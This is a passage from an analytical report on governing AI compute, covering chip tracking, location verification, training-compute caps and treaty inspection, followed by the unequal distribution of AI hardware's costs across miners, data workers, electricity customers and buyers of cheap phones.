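- Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. They can't measure the talent of researchers in the same way.
- Only a few companies make the chips and the machines behind them, so governments have few places to watch.

GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* lists three ways governments could use these properties. They could track compute to see who is developing AI (visibility), subsidise or limit access to compute (allocation), and restrict or cut off people who break the rules (enforcement).

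### The four properties in 2026

Large sites have become easier to detect because they use more power. Sastry and colleagues' example was a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which draws a little over 25 megawatts. The xAI turbines that campaigners counted from the air in Memphis could supply about 420 megawatts. But any fixed amount of computing has become harder to detect, because 8,800 of NVIDIA's B200s can do the work of 20,000 H100s with about 16 megawatts. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its owner runs in it, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge.

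Denying someone access to AI chips works best before the chips are sold, or when the customer only rents them. A cloud company can close an account in minutes, but nobody can recall a chip once its buyer has resold it. Smugglers brought an estimated 140,000 chips into China in 2024, which suggests that governments lose considerable control after the sale.

Chips are still easy to count and measure, but it has become harder to judge a model's capabilities from the compute used to train it. In February 2024, no publicly known model had used 10²⁶ operations in training. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 passed that mark a year later. Better training methods also now get more out of every operation. Sastry and colleagues call training compute only a high-level proxy for what a model can do.

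The concentration of suppliers has weakened least, since ASML, TSMC and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) still dominate their stages of the supply chain. China is the main exception. Its own chips are a small share of the world's total, but the calculations below show that their number is not negligible.

### Tools from the factory to the chip

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposed mechanisms by how ready they are. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research, while those that need research have no working prototype. The ratings are one engineer's reading of published work, so they may miss secret projects. The table shows the main tools in roughly the order they would apply to a chip.

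| Tool | What it could prove | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records of tool and chip sales | Roughly how many chips a country has made or bought | Usable now; full control of production near-term |
| Chip registry | Who is supposed to hold each chip | Near-term |
| Location checks | That a chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
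| Data-centre reports | Which customers used how many chips, and for how long | Billing data usable now; identity checks near-term |
| Power and satellite data | That a site uses as much power as a large AI cluster | Usable now for rough detection |
| On-site inspection | How many chips a declared site holds | Usable now |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip has done | Needs research |

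**Sales records** give an upper limit on how many accelerators exist. ASML has a record of every EUV machine it has sold, and TSMC knows how many wafers it has processed for each customer. Customs statistics can also reveal unusual shipments through third countries. These records are reliable only if the information about the buyer is accurate, as the TSMC die in Huawei's accelerator showed.

**A registry** would give each chip a number at the factory and record its owners until it was destroyed. This is feasible because fewer than two dozen plants could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. But a registry shows only where a chip should be, and unreported resales make it less accurate. The registry would also be valuable to spies.

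**Location checks** use the speed of light to work out the farthest a chip can be from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,200 kilometres there and back. The chip is therefore within 600 kilometres of Singapore and can't be in China. A slow answer proves much less, because the network may be busy. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers around the world would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

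The check fails if someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't answer, so the rules must also specify what happens then.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, has called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who once designed chips, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). NVIDIA has not confirmed this. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, says prototypes already run on H100s. Alphabet uses similar technology to track its own TPUs, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.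 Location checks therefore probably work when a chip's owner cooperates, but it is much less certain how well they withstand an owner who doesn't.

**Data-centre reports** would rely largely on information that cloud companies already collect for billing. Software can also guess from a job's use of power and networks whether it is AI training, and in one set of tests it was right 95 per cent of the time. Even at that accuracy, most alerts would be false if large training runs were rare. If a company ran 10,000 big jobs a year and regulators wanted to know about 20 of them, a classifier with a 5 per cent error rate in either direction would find 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 500 other jobs. Each cloud company also sees only its own customers, and developers with their own data centres have no cloud company to report on them.

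**Power and satellite data** can reveal undeclared sites. Infrared images show a data centre's heat, and utilities know which customers use a lot of electricity. But climate simulations and other scientific computing can look much the same as AI training in this data, and Ansari found no published study of how often the method would raise false alarms. The method also misses small projects. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used an average of only about 150 kilowatts.

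**On-chip metering** would count operations inside the chip. H100s already have counters, but NVIDIA designed them to help engineers find faults, not to resist tampering by a dishonest owner. One stronger design adds a separate processor in a tamper-proof case that monitors everything going in and out of the AI chip. Another spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which disables part of it when a licence runs out. At 40,000 transistors per block, these would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or only 0.5 per cent.

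Metering is hard to secure because the owner has the chip and can attack it in a laboratory. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the secure areas of ordinary processors. Ansari argues that metering doesn't have to be unbreakable. For a company, cheating only has to cost more than complying. For a government, tampering should leave traces that inspectors can find later, which is also how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) protects its seals and cameras at nuclear sites.

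### Tools already in law

Laws so far rely mainly on computing thresholds and figures that developers report themselves. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must assess that risk and report serious incidents. An American executive order of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's frontier-AI law of 2025 also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

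The American remote-access rule of November 2026 requires data centres to check on Chinese customers, but not to report what American developers train.

The US may next require checks on the location of exported chips. The Chip Security Act would require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad, so that the US government can tell whether they have been diverted. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), sets a deadline of one year after the bill becomes law. It lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including location signals and "periodic" audits. Rehman argues that audits should come at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections can, because an owner who knows the date can prepare.

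The act was one of three chip bills that Congress considered adding to its annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes this plan as an escalation of the rivalry with China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to add three such bills. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

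Even if the Chip Security Act becomes law, it will cover only chips outside the United States, and it will require checks on where those chips are but not on what their owners train with them. No international agreement yet uses any of these tools to limit AI training.

### A cap of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The number of chips that a run of this size needs is:

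N = C / (F × u × t)

As in the formula for metal use, C is the number of operations, F the chip's peak speed and u the share of it reached in practice. The new term, t, is the length of the run in seconds. A B200 does 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of peak, a run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds) needs:

N = 10²⁶ / (2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 12,900

| Chip | Number needed for 100 days | Power, including servers and cooling |
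|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 92,700 | 56 megawatts |
| H100 (2022) | 29,200 | 41 megawatts |
| B200 (2024) | 12,900 | 26 megawatts |

The most obvious record is the sale. At an assumed $35,000 each, 12,900 B200s cost about $450 million, and they fill 180 racks of 72. But TSMC's packaging capacity in 2025 was enough for about 9.5 million accelerators, so a registry missing one chip in 700 could omit a whole cluster of this size. If all the chips smuggled into China in 2024 had been as fast as H100s and had ended up in one place, they could have supported nearly five such runs at once.

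Electricity records are less helpful here. Many ordinary data centres and factories use 26 megawatts, so the utility's figures alone wouldn't be enough to identify the run. A run ten times as large needs about 260 megawatts, which is much harder to overlook. If the developer rents the chips, the cloud company's bills are the best evidence, because few customers use 13,000 accelerators for more than three months.

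The same training run spread over a whole year needs only 3,500 B200s, drawing 7 megawatts, so monitoring has to cover clusters much smaller than a fast run requires. The cluster threshold in the American executive order equalled about 44,000 B200s, more than three times the number in the earlier example. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a far stricter treaty, which would cap training at 10²⁴ operations and monitor clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the cap.

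### Proving that no run took place

Scher and Thiergart consider how rival governments could check each other's declared data centres. One method is compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator records what the chips do to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

The B200 run above takes 31 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 B200s has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so the run would use 3.5 per cent of them. To rule out such a run, inspectors must account for more than 96.5 per cent of the site's chip-hours. If a country has several large sites, the unexplained chip-hours at all of them must add up to less than 31 million.

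To check the records, inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both governments trust. Building one would be hard, since each side would fear that the other could steal its models there. Another method limits the connections between chips. Chips in a group of, say, 128 could have fast links to each other but only slow links outside the group. The groups could still send text to users, but couldn't efficiently exchange the much larger updates that training requires. Inspectors checking these limits would need access to the equipment but not to anyone's code.

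Scher and Thiergart think this method is promising. Ansari is more sceptical because researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so a limit that works today may not work in a few years.

Ansari concludes that the tools most needed for a treaty are also the least ready. Ansari cites estimates that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread through the world's data centres. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one version of the separate monitoring processor, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips.

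But Ansari rates on-site inspection as usable now and includes it among the core tools for a treaty. Scher and Thiergart likewise find that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and interview staff, and governments could protect whistleblowers. For the next few years, the main question is therefore whether the United States and China would let each other's inspectors in, especially to military sites.

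### The closing window

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether they want to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. The paper describes a regime that caps training compute, moves all large clusters into monitored data centres, tracks new chips and restricts research that would make the cap ineffective.

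The argument for controlling hardware depends on the need to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a handful can run the finished model. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Barnett therefore classes creating such a model as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse.

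Barnett wants governments to keep chip production concentrated, because a few factories are easier to monitor than many. Under this proposal, governments would allow exports of chipmaking machines only to countries likely to accept monitoring later, and would encourage small customers to rent chips instead of buying them.

This conflicts only slightly with American and Japanese efforts to depend less on Taiwan. TSMC's new fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto give inspectors more sites to visit, but the fabs belong to the same company and are in countries that already cooperate on export controls. An independent Chinese chip industry would be a much bigger change.

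Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and recommends acting early for that reason. But this reasoning could justify restrictions at almost any time. It is more convincing for cheap measures that are useful anyway, such as tracking chips, than for limits on research.

### Cheaper and distributed training

Better algorithms are the most serious threat to a fixed cap. Estimates cited by Barnett suggest that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, a capability that requires the 12,900 B200s in the example would require only 129, fewer than two racks, after just over four years. At the higher rate, this would take less than 14 months.

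Developers with the most compute benefit from better algorithms too, so the most capable models should still appear first in the largest clusters. Monitoring those clusters could give governments time to prepare before others catch up. This argument works if the aim is early warning. If the aim is to prevent a capability permanently, governments would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research, as Barnett proposes, and research is much harder to inspect than hardware.

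A cap on training also misses some ways of improving a model. Developers can give a finished model more computing time for each answer, or train a small model on the output of a large one. Ansari finds almost no proposals for governing the compute that models use after training.

Distributed training could make large training runs harder to detect, because a developer might use many small clusters instead of a single large one. So far, distributed runs have been much smaller than centralized frontier runs. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that volunteers and companies trained across three continents in 2024, took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the cap in the example. Distributed runs have grown since then, and frontier companies keep publishing better methods. Distributed training still needs about as many chips in total, so a registry would be more useful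 against it than a search for large buildings.

### Rival chipmakers

Foreign governments can't put meters in chips that China designs and makes itself, and they may not know how many exist. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 800 trillion operations per second, so 36,000 of them could complete the run in the example. The US government estimated that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, which would be enough for five such runs at once if all of them were 910Cs.

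In Ansari's scenarios, the supply chain becomes too dispersed for hardware controls to work sometime between about 2032 and 2036. On-chip tools begun now would come into wide use between about 2032 and 2034, which might be just in time or too late. These dates are rough guesses, but they show why a delay of a few years matters.

An agreement that included China would have less of this problem, because inspectors could count chips at Chinese factories as well. Barnett recommends both diplomacy with China and limits on its access to chipmaking machines, but the limits may make China less willing to sign an agreement. In a game-theoretic model cited by Ansari, very strict controls can also speed up a rival's own industry.

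### Privacy and the power to switch chips off

Monitoring can expose trade secrets and private data, and Sastry and colleagues warn that governments could misuse it. These risks vary by tool. A location check only needs to reveal which country a chip is in, and a cloud company can report chip-hours without looking at customers' data. Proving exactly what a customer trained is far more intrusive. Secure areas on the chip might one day let inspectors check a claim without seeing the model, but Ansari judges that this needs research.

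Remote off-switches raise a bigger problem. American companies design most AI chips, so if the US government could disable them anywhere, every hospital, bank and army that used them would depend on its goodwill. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports the concern that even location checks could drive foreign customers away from American technology. Those customers would probably buy from China instead, which would reduce the concentration of supply that the controls depend on. For now, though, China has few chips to spare.

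Governments could reduce the danger by separating monitoring from control, so that a failed location check leads to an inspection while the chip keeps working. Some proposals instead combine the two. Barnett wants chips to work only if they confirm their location, and Foster plans a bill that would let a GPU connect only after its operating licence has been checked.

Another proposal would require several governments to give approval before anyone can disable a chip or start a very large training run. This would prevent one country from disabling chips on its own, but depending on the voting rules, it could also let a country block action against itself. Ansari considers shared control over training runs speculative, and nobody has built a prototype.

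## How the costs and gains are distributed

Monitoring can reveal who uses AI chips, but it doesn't help the people harmed by the chips' production and operation. Most research on these people covers one cost in one place, such as deaths at a mine or electricity bills in one region. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) instead examines the supply of minerals together with the supply of "data work", in which people label recordings, check a model's answers or occasionally stand in for the software. Some poorer countries export both minerals and data work, although data work isn't part of the hardware chain.

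### Argentina and Madagascar

Argentina sells lithium and data work to the United States. Argentina has about a fifth of the world's known lithium resources. Economic instability has discouraged investors from building processing plants there, so it exports mostly raw material, and its income rises and falls with the lithium price. A UN commission counted 28 social conflicts over mining of all kinds in Argentina in 2022.

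Many of Argentina's data workers are university-educated men in their twenties and thirties who have another job and want to earn dollars. The platforms that hire them pay little and provide no benefits, so workers rely on their main employer for social protection. Tubaro calls this free-riding on the Argentine economy.

Madagascar exports nickel and cobalt, mostly from Ambatovy, a mine owned by a Japanese and a South Korean company. It also sells data work to France. In 2021 mining provided 32.2 per cent of the country's exports and 4.8 per cent of its GDP, but only 1.07 per cent of government revenue, less than a quarter of mining's share of GDP.

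Malagasy data workers usually have an office and a salary, and three-quarters have degrees. But the pay is so low that many live with their parents, who in effect subsidise the French clients. Promotion is rare because clients keep control of the work or give management jobs to contractors in North Africa.

Tubaro relies on official statistics and earlier research, including surveys of data workers. The statistics don't separate AI from other industries, so the study can't show how much of the lithium, nickel or cobalt goes into AI hardware. Most lithium goes into batteries, especially for cars, and most nickel into stainless steel. The evidence about data work is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI causes harm at these mines. The study covers only two countries, so it can't show how common the pattern is, and it leaves out electronic waste.

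Schön and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their assessment, which Germany's research ministry funded. They find that environmental harm falls disproportionately on marginalised communities, while a few resource-rich actors get most of the benefits. They base this on a literature review, illustrated with six interviews. One researcher selected the literature, nearly all of it in English. Their finding also covers harm from uses of AI, such as in farming and oil production. Both works support the view that harms and benefits are distributed unequally, but neither measures how unequally.

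### Why cheap phones are disappearing

Some of the clearest figures concern people who may never have used AI. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the market-research firm IDC expects memory shortages to make phones and computers much more expensive. The table shows IDC's forecast of December 2026. The 2025 average phone price, the 2025 PC total and the 2026 phone total are worked out from IDC's percentages.

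| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average smartphone price | $455 | $586 (up 28.7%) | $682 (up 16.5%) |
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Of these, under $200 | 533 million | no figure | about 180 million |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

On these figures, buyers will spend over $70 billion more on smartphones in 2027 than in 2025 and get 314 million fewer of them.

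The companies that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also make most of the ordinary memory in phones and PCs. *Samsung and SK Hynix Near 190 Trillion Won in Third Quarter* (Kwon, 2026) cites an estimate that HBM's share of Samsung's capacity for working memory will rise from 27 per cent in 2025 to 40 per cent in 2027. Data centres also buy large amounts of ordinary memory and storage. According to IDC, supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available capacity.

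Rising memory prices affect cheap phones most because memory makes up so much of their cost. In early 2026 it accounted for more than 64 per cent of the component cost of phones priced below $99 (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Sub-$400 smartphone shipments to take a knock*). Memory prices then rose by another 80 to 90 per cent in a single quarter. If a manufacturer kept the same memory in its phones, an 80 per cent rise would add 51 per cent to their component cost (0.64 × 80). By contrast, the price of gallium hardly affects the cost of a chip.

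Manufacturers are therefore giving up on the cheapest models. Shipments of phones under $100 fell by almost 60 per cent in the second quarter, according to IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026). *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that cheap computers are also becoming scarcer.

The average price overstates the increase for any particular phone. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) explains that the average rises when cheap models disappear, even if no other price changes. Suppose phones under $200 sell for $140 on average. IDC's figures then imply that the average price of all other phones will rise from $684 in 2025 to $808 in 2027, or 18 per cent, while the overall average rises by 50 per cent. The true increase is probably more than 18 per cent, because phones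 that used to cost $180 and now cost $220 lower the average of the more expensive group. As cheap models disappear, however, someone with $150 to spend may be unable to buy a new smartphone.

Smartphone shipments have fallen most steeply in Africa. Telecompaper's *African smartphone shipments plunge 40% in Q3* reports shipments of 13.7 million in the third quarter of 2026, down from 22.8 million a year earlier, and attributes the fall to weak currencies as well as component costs. The previous year had been unusually good, but shipments were still about a quarter lower than in the same quarter of 2024. Ifeng's *Down 40%! The World's Worst-Hit Phone Market Is Born* (2026) reports that African shipments of phones under $100 fell by nearly 70 per cent, while sales of basic phones without apps rose by 27 per cent.

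Many people could hardly afford a smartphone even before most of this increase. At the end of 2025, the cheapest internet-enabled phones cost 44 per cent of a month's income for the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries, and 76 per cent for the poorest fifth in sub-Saharan Africa. These figures come from the GSMA, which represents mobile operators and has a commercial interest in cheaper phones.

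Memory makers are earning record profits. Xinhua's *SK hynix smashes records in Q3 revenue, profit amid global AI boom* (2026) reports that SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.33 trillion won (over $62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than seven times as much as a year earlier. This was 80 per cent of its revenue. ServerNews' *Samsung Reports Record Third-Quarter Operating Profit* (2026) reports that Samsung made an operating profit of $80.5 billion across all its businesses in the same quarter. Much of this money comes from AI companies, which also pay the higher prices.

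Forecasts differ on how long the shortage will last and how far smartphone shipments will fall. IDC expects relief in the second half of 2028, while SK Hynix expects the shortage to continue until 2030. For 2027, IDC forecasts a 12.6 per cent drop in shipments, while Counterpoint expects a 6 per cent drop.

### Gains and losses by group

The table brings these figures together with others from along the supply chain. "Not measured" means that no reliable figure is available.

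| Group | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Miners at Rubaya | A few dollars a day | More than 200 deaths in one landslide in January 2026 |
| Factory workers | Wages from AI hardware: not measured | Eight leukaemia deaths among women operators at one Korean chip company, against 2.7 expected; current risk not measured |
| Data-centre neighbours | Local jobs and taxes: not measured | Peak nitrogen dioxide up 79% near xAI's Memphis site, average up 3%; illness not measured |
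| Electricity customers in PJM | Use of AI: not measured | Roughly $45 per resident a year in capacity charges |
| Producer states (Madagascar) | 1.07% of government revenue, from all mining | Damage to land and wildlife: not measured |
| Chip firms | Over $62 billion in operating profit in one quarter (SK Hynix) | $4.5 billion charge after a US export restriction (NVIDIA) |
| AI firms | Compute to train and sell models: share of profit not measured | Higher hardware prices: total not measured |
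| AI users | Access to AI, often free: value not measured | More expensive devices: phones above $200 up roughly 18% from 2025 to 2027 |
| Buyers of cheap phones | Access to AI if they can get online: not measured | About 350 million fewer phones under $200 in 2027 than in 2025 |

These figures can't be added up. Some cover a single mine or company, and there is no agreed way to weigh a death against an electricity bill. The groups also overlap, since a household in Ohio may use AI every day, pay PJM's charges and own shares in NVIDIA through a pension fund.

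The gaps in the table are systematic, because large companies have to publish their profits but nobody has to publish how many miners or subcontracted workers fall ill. A total based only on the available numbers would therefore tend to understate the losses of the poorest groups.

### Wages, access and AI's small share

Defenders of the present arrangement can point to gains in producer countries. The Ambatovy nickel and cobalt mine is the largest foreign investment Madagascar has ever had. Argentine data workers earn dollars during an economic crisis, and they quit less often than data workers in neighbouring countries. Mining at Rubaya, in eastern Congo, pays badly, but when buyers abandoned the region after 2010, infant deaths rose near the affected mines.

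This is a good argument against simply ending the trade. It is a much weaker defence of the trade's terms, because people can be better off with a bad job than with none and still receive an unfairly small share of what they help to produce. AI's contribution to wages and public revenue is also unknown. If AI uses only a small part of a country's minerals, it accounts for only a small part of the benefits too.

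AI also benefits people far from Silicon Valley. A student in Nairobi can use many of the same models as one in New York, often for free, and companies elsewhere can build on models with public weights. But the student needs a device to use them. The GSMA counts 3.4 billion people who don't use mobile internet, though more than 90 per cent of them live within reach of a mobile broadband network. It names handset cost as the biggest obstacle. The companies that offer free AI are also helping to raise the price of the phones people need to use it.

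The argument from AI's small share of demand is strong for minerals. AI hardware almost certainly uses less than 2 per cent of the world's newly mined tantalum, and a frontier training run uses up a tiny fraction of the copper produced in a year.

The argument fails for memory, where AI takes about half of the capacity, and for PJM's capacity auctions, where data centres accounted for 46 per cent of the cost over four years. AI may well harm more poor people by raising the price of phones than by increasing demand for minerals, although losing access to a phone is far less serious than dying in a mine.

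### Who should pay

Philosophers who study distributional justice, the question of how benefits and burdens ought to be shared, often use three principles to assign the cost of a harm:

- **The polluter pays.** Whoever causes the harm should bear its cost. The OECD adopted a version of this for environmental policy in 1972. It gives polluters a reason to stop, but it fails when they are too poor to pay or beyond anyone's reach.
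- **The beneficiary pays.** Whoever gains from the harm should help to repair it, even without having caused it. An obvious objection is that people may have had no way to refuse the benefit.
- **Those able pay.** The richest should contribute most, whatever their part in the harm. This raises money, but does less to discourage the people responsible.

Tubaro takes the first view, writing that AI's main producers "trigger the footprint and therefore should bear responsibility for it". The table shows how all three principles apply to a miner at Rubaya and an electricity customer in PJM's region.

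| Principle | Who pays for harm to the miner | Who pays for the customer's higher bill |
|---|---|---|
| The polluter pays | M23, smugglers and every industry that buys the tantalum, with AI firms paying 2% or less of the buyers' share | Mostly data-centre owners |
| The beneficiary pays | M23, traders, electronics firms and their customers | Owners of existing power plants, then data-centre owners |
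| Those able pay | Rich companies and governments | Large companies and well-off households |

The first two principles lead to different remedies for the customer because data centres raised the auction price, but much of the extra money went to the owners of existing power plants. These owners did nothing wrong and added little capacity. Under the beneficiary principle they should return some of the money, while under the polluter principle they could keep it and data centres would compensate the customer. The ability-to-pay principle would protect poor households but might leave rich ones with a higher bill.

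In the miner's case, the size of AI companies' benefit depends on how it is measured. A Vera Rubin rack contains an estimated 35 grams of tantalum, which costs about $14 at $400 a kilogram. If the price doubled to pay for safer mines, 100,000 racks would cost AI companies only $1.4 million more. They therefore gain very little from cheap tantalum, but far more if the benefit includes all the income from servers that contain it.

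The principles differ most in how they treat the customer relative to the miner. Under the polluter-pays principle, AI firms owe the customer most of the increase in the bill but owe the miner almost nothing, although the miner has lost far more. Under the ability-to-pay principle, the miner is owed more than the customer. The customer's $45 a year is more than the miner earns in a week, so most American households would be among those expected to help.

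One solution is to combine the principles. In *Climate Change and the Duties of the Advantaged* (2010), the philosopher Simon Caney argues that polluters should generally pay for climate change, and that those able to pay should contribute where that principle falls short. By the same reasoning, data-centre owners would cover the costs they add in PJM. Rich companies and governments would pay for safer mining in Congo because M23 won't, and AI firms would contribute according to both their wealth and their use of tantalum.

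### Who gets a say

Affected people may also demand a say in the decision itself. This demand is separate from the question of who pays, because officials can compensate a community in full without asking whether it wanted the project, or consult it and then give it nothing.

Electricity customers already have some say. Consumer advocates can challenge PJM's plans before the federal regulator, and voters can replace the state officials who divide the costs. Miners have almost no say, because an armed group controls their site and foreign governments wrote the rules on conflict minerals.

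A formal right to be consulted is of little use to people who don't know what is being sold or what it is worth. Tubaro cites research suggesting that almost half of Madagascar's population doesn't know how large the country's mineral wealth is.

People who need a cheap phone have no obvious place to complain. Long-term contracts already cover more than half of SK Hynix's production capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). The GSMA has asked memory makers to supply more affordable parts for basic smartphones and to discuss the problem with governments and development banks. But the GSMA represents mobile operators, and people who can't afford a phone aren't yet their customers.

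## Using supply-chain power to reduce the harms

People priced out of a phone have no influence over memory makers, but the companies that buy AI hardware do. In principle, NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and a few others could refuse to buy from suppliers that harm workers or neighbours. The argument that this would work has four premises:

- A few firms buy most of the key inputs.
- They can find out where those inputs come from.
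- Better conditions would cost little beside the price of a chip.
- Somebody can make the firms act.

### Testing the argument

A few firms buy most of the parts made specially for AI. In late 2025, NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon bought nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and used most of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. But they buy only a tiny share of raw materials such as tin and tantalum, so they have much more buying power over chip factories than over mines, where conditions are often worst.

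Shortages also weaken buyers' influence over factories, because a memory maker that has sold its whole output can easily replace a demanding customer. Buyers have more influence when a supplier needs a long-term order to justify a new plant. NVIDIA's November 2026 deal with the substrate maker Kinsus was one such opportunity. Similar contracts could require suppliers to repay migrant workers' recruitment fees or keep health records for subcontractors.

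Chip designers also know which factories make their wafers and memory. They may not know what is in a trade-secret chemical, but they can ask the supplier. Minerals are much harder to trace, because smelters mix ore from many mines.

Safer mining would add almost nothing to the price of a chip. An NVIDIA A100 card contains 20.3 grams of tin, which costs 81 cents at $40 a kilogram. If the card sells for $10,000, doubling the price of tin to pay for safer mines would add 0.008 per cent to its price. Doubling the price of copper, the card's main metal, would add less than 0.2 per cent, based on the average of $13,070 a tonne that Akimitsu gives for the first half of 2026.

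But the cost to AI firms is low only because they buy so little. The tin in 100,000 Vera Rubin racks would cost an extra $28 million, which would improve conditions for about 0.2 per cent of the world's tin mining. Doubling the price of all newly mined tin would cost around $12 billion a year, and other industries would pay nearly all of it.

A higher price doesn't make a mine safer by itself. M23 officials say their tax on Rubaya's coltan is a share of its value, so doubling the price would double the group's income from the tax. To make the mine safer, the extra money has to pay for specific improvements that an inspector can check, such as tunnel supports.

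Nobody has published an estimate of what better protection for chip workers would cost, but the industry can afford to spend a lot on it. SK Hynix's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 would be enough to pay about 555,000 workers the maximum amount each under Samsung's settlement.

### Why buyers have done so little

A company that doesn't know where its tantalum comes from is hard to blame for conditions at the mine, so it has little reason to investigate. If it does find abuses, it is usually cheaper to stop buying from the country than to improve the mine. Other buyers then take the ore, as Chinese smelters did when American companies stopped importing tantalum ore from Rwanda.

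Carmakers have this problem too, although they buy far more cobalt than AI companies do. Jacques Mukena, a researcher at the Congolese think tank Ebuteli, told African Business (*Fears that DR Congo's cobalt quotas could deepen corruption*, 2025) that electric-car makers have minimal leverage over Congo's mines because they buy refined cobalt from China or Finland.

Some refiners are also state-owned. Two state-owned groups control China's rare-earth mining quotas, and they have little reason to accept conditions from an American chip company that badly needs magnets. Akimitsu adds that competition authorities can't reach stages under foreign or state control. Beijing may also punish companies that refuse to buy Chinese goods. In February 2025 it blacklisted PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, after accusing the company of boycotting cotton from Xinjiang in western China.

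Voluntary audits have mostly failed to overcome these problems, which leaves the question of whether laws can.

### Due diligence and forced-labour laws

The European Union's 2024 due diligence directive requires large companies to look for and address serious human rights and environmental abuses among their suppliers, as far back as the mine. Under a revision agreed in December 2025, it covers EU companies only if they have more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in annual turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. It also covers foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion of turnover in the EU, which should include the largest cloud companies. Unlike the EU's conflict-minerals regulation, the directive applies to companies that buy finished servers.

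The duties don't begin until July 2029, so there are no enforcement results yet. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, but the revision dropped the EU-wide rules on compensation, so victims will have to rely on national law.

Under a similar French law, a Paris court in 2023 ordered the postal company La Poste to map its risks properly and assess its subcontractors based on those risks. The court declined to order specific protections for workers. Better planning by the company may eventually help them, but the ruling didn't guarantee that.

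American import law acts faster. The Tariff Act of 1930 bans imports made with forced labour, and since June 2022 customs officers have had to presume that anything made even partly in Xinjiang falls under the ban unless the importer proves otherwise. By August 2025, officers had stopped more than 16,000 shipments worth about $3.7 billion and refused entry to over 10,000 of them. Most of the value was in electronics, especially solar equipment. These figures show that the law changes what enters the United States. They don't show whether conditions in Xinjiang have improved, since exporters can sell the goods elsewhere.

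The law could also affect chips. Xinjiang is a major producer of silicon metal, the raw material for wafers, and Akimitsu puts China's share of world production at 87 per cent.

For most other places, American officials need evidence about particular goods. Amnesty's finding that M23 forced miners to work underground could support a ban on Rubaya's coltan, but nobody can identify the tantalum from it inside a server. Presuming that all coltan from the region is mined with forced labor would remove the need for such evidence, but it could hurt miners' families, as the boycotts after 2010 did.

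The EU's ban on forced-labour goods is due to apply from December 2027. It will cover goods from every country, including EU members, but the authorities must prove that forced labour was used. If the forced labour is traced to a replaceable part, the seller only has to remove that part.

### Public money

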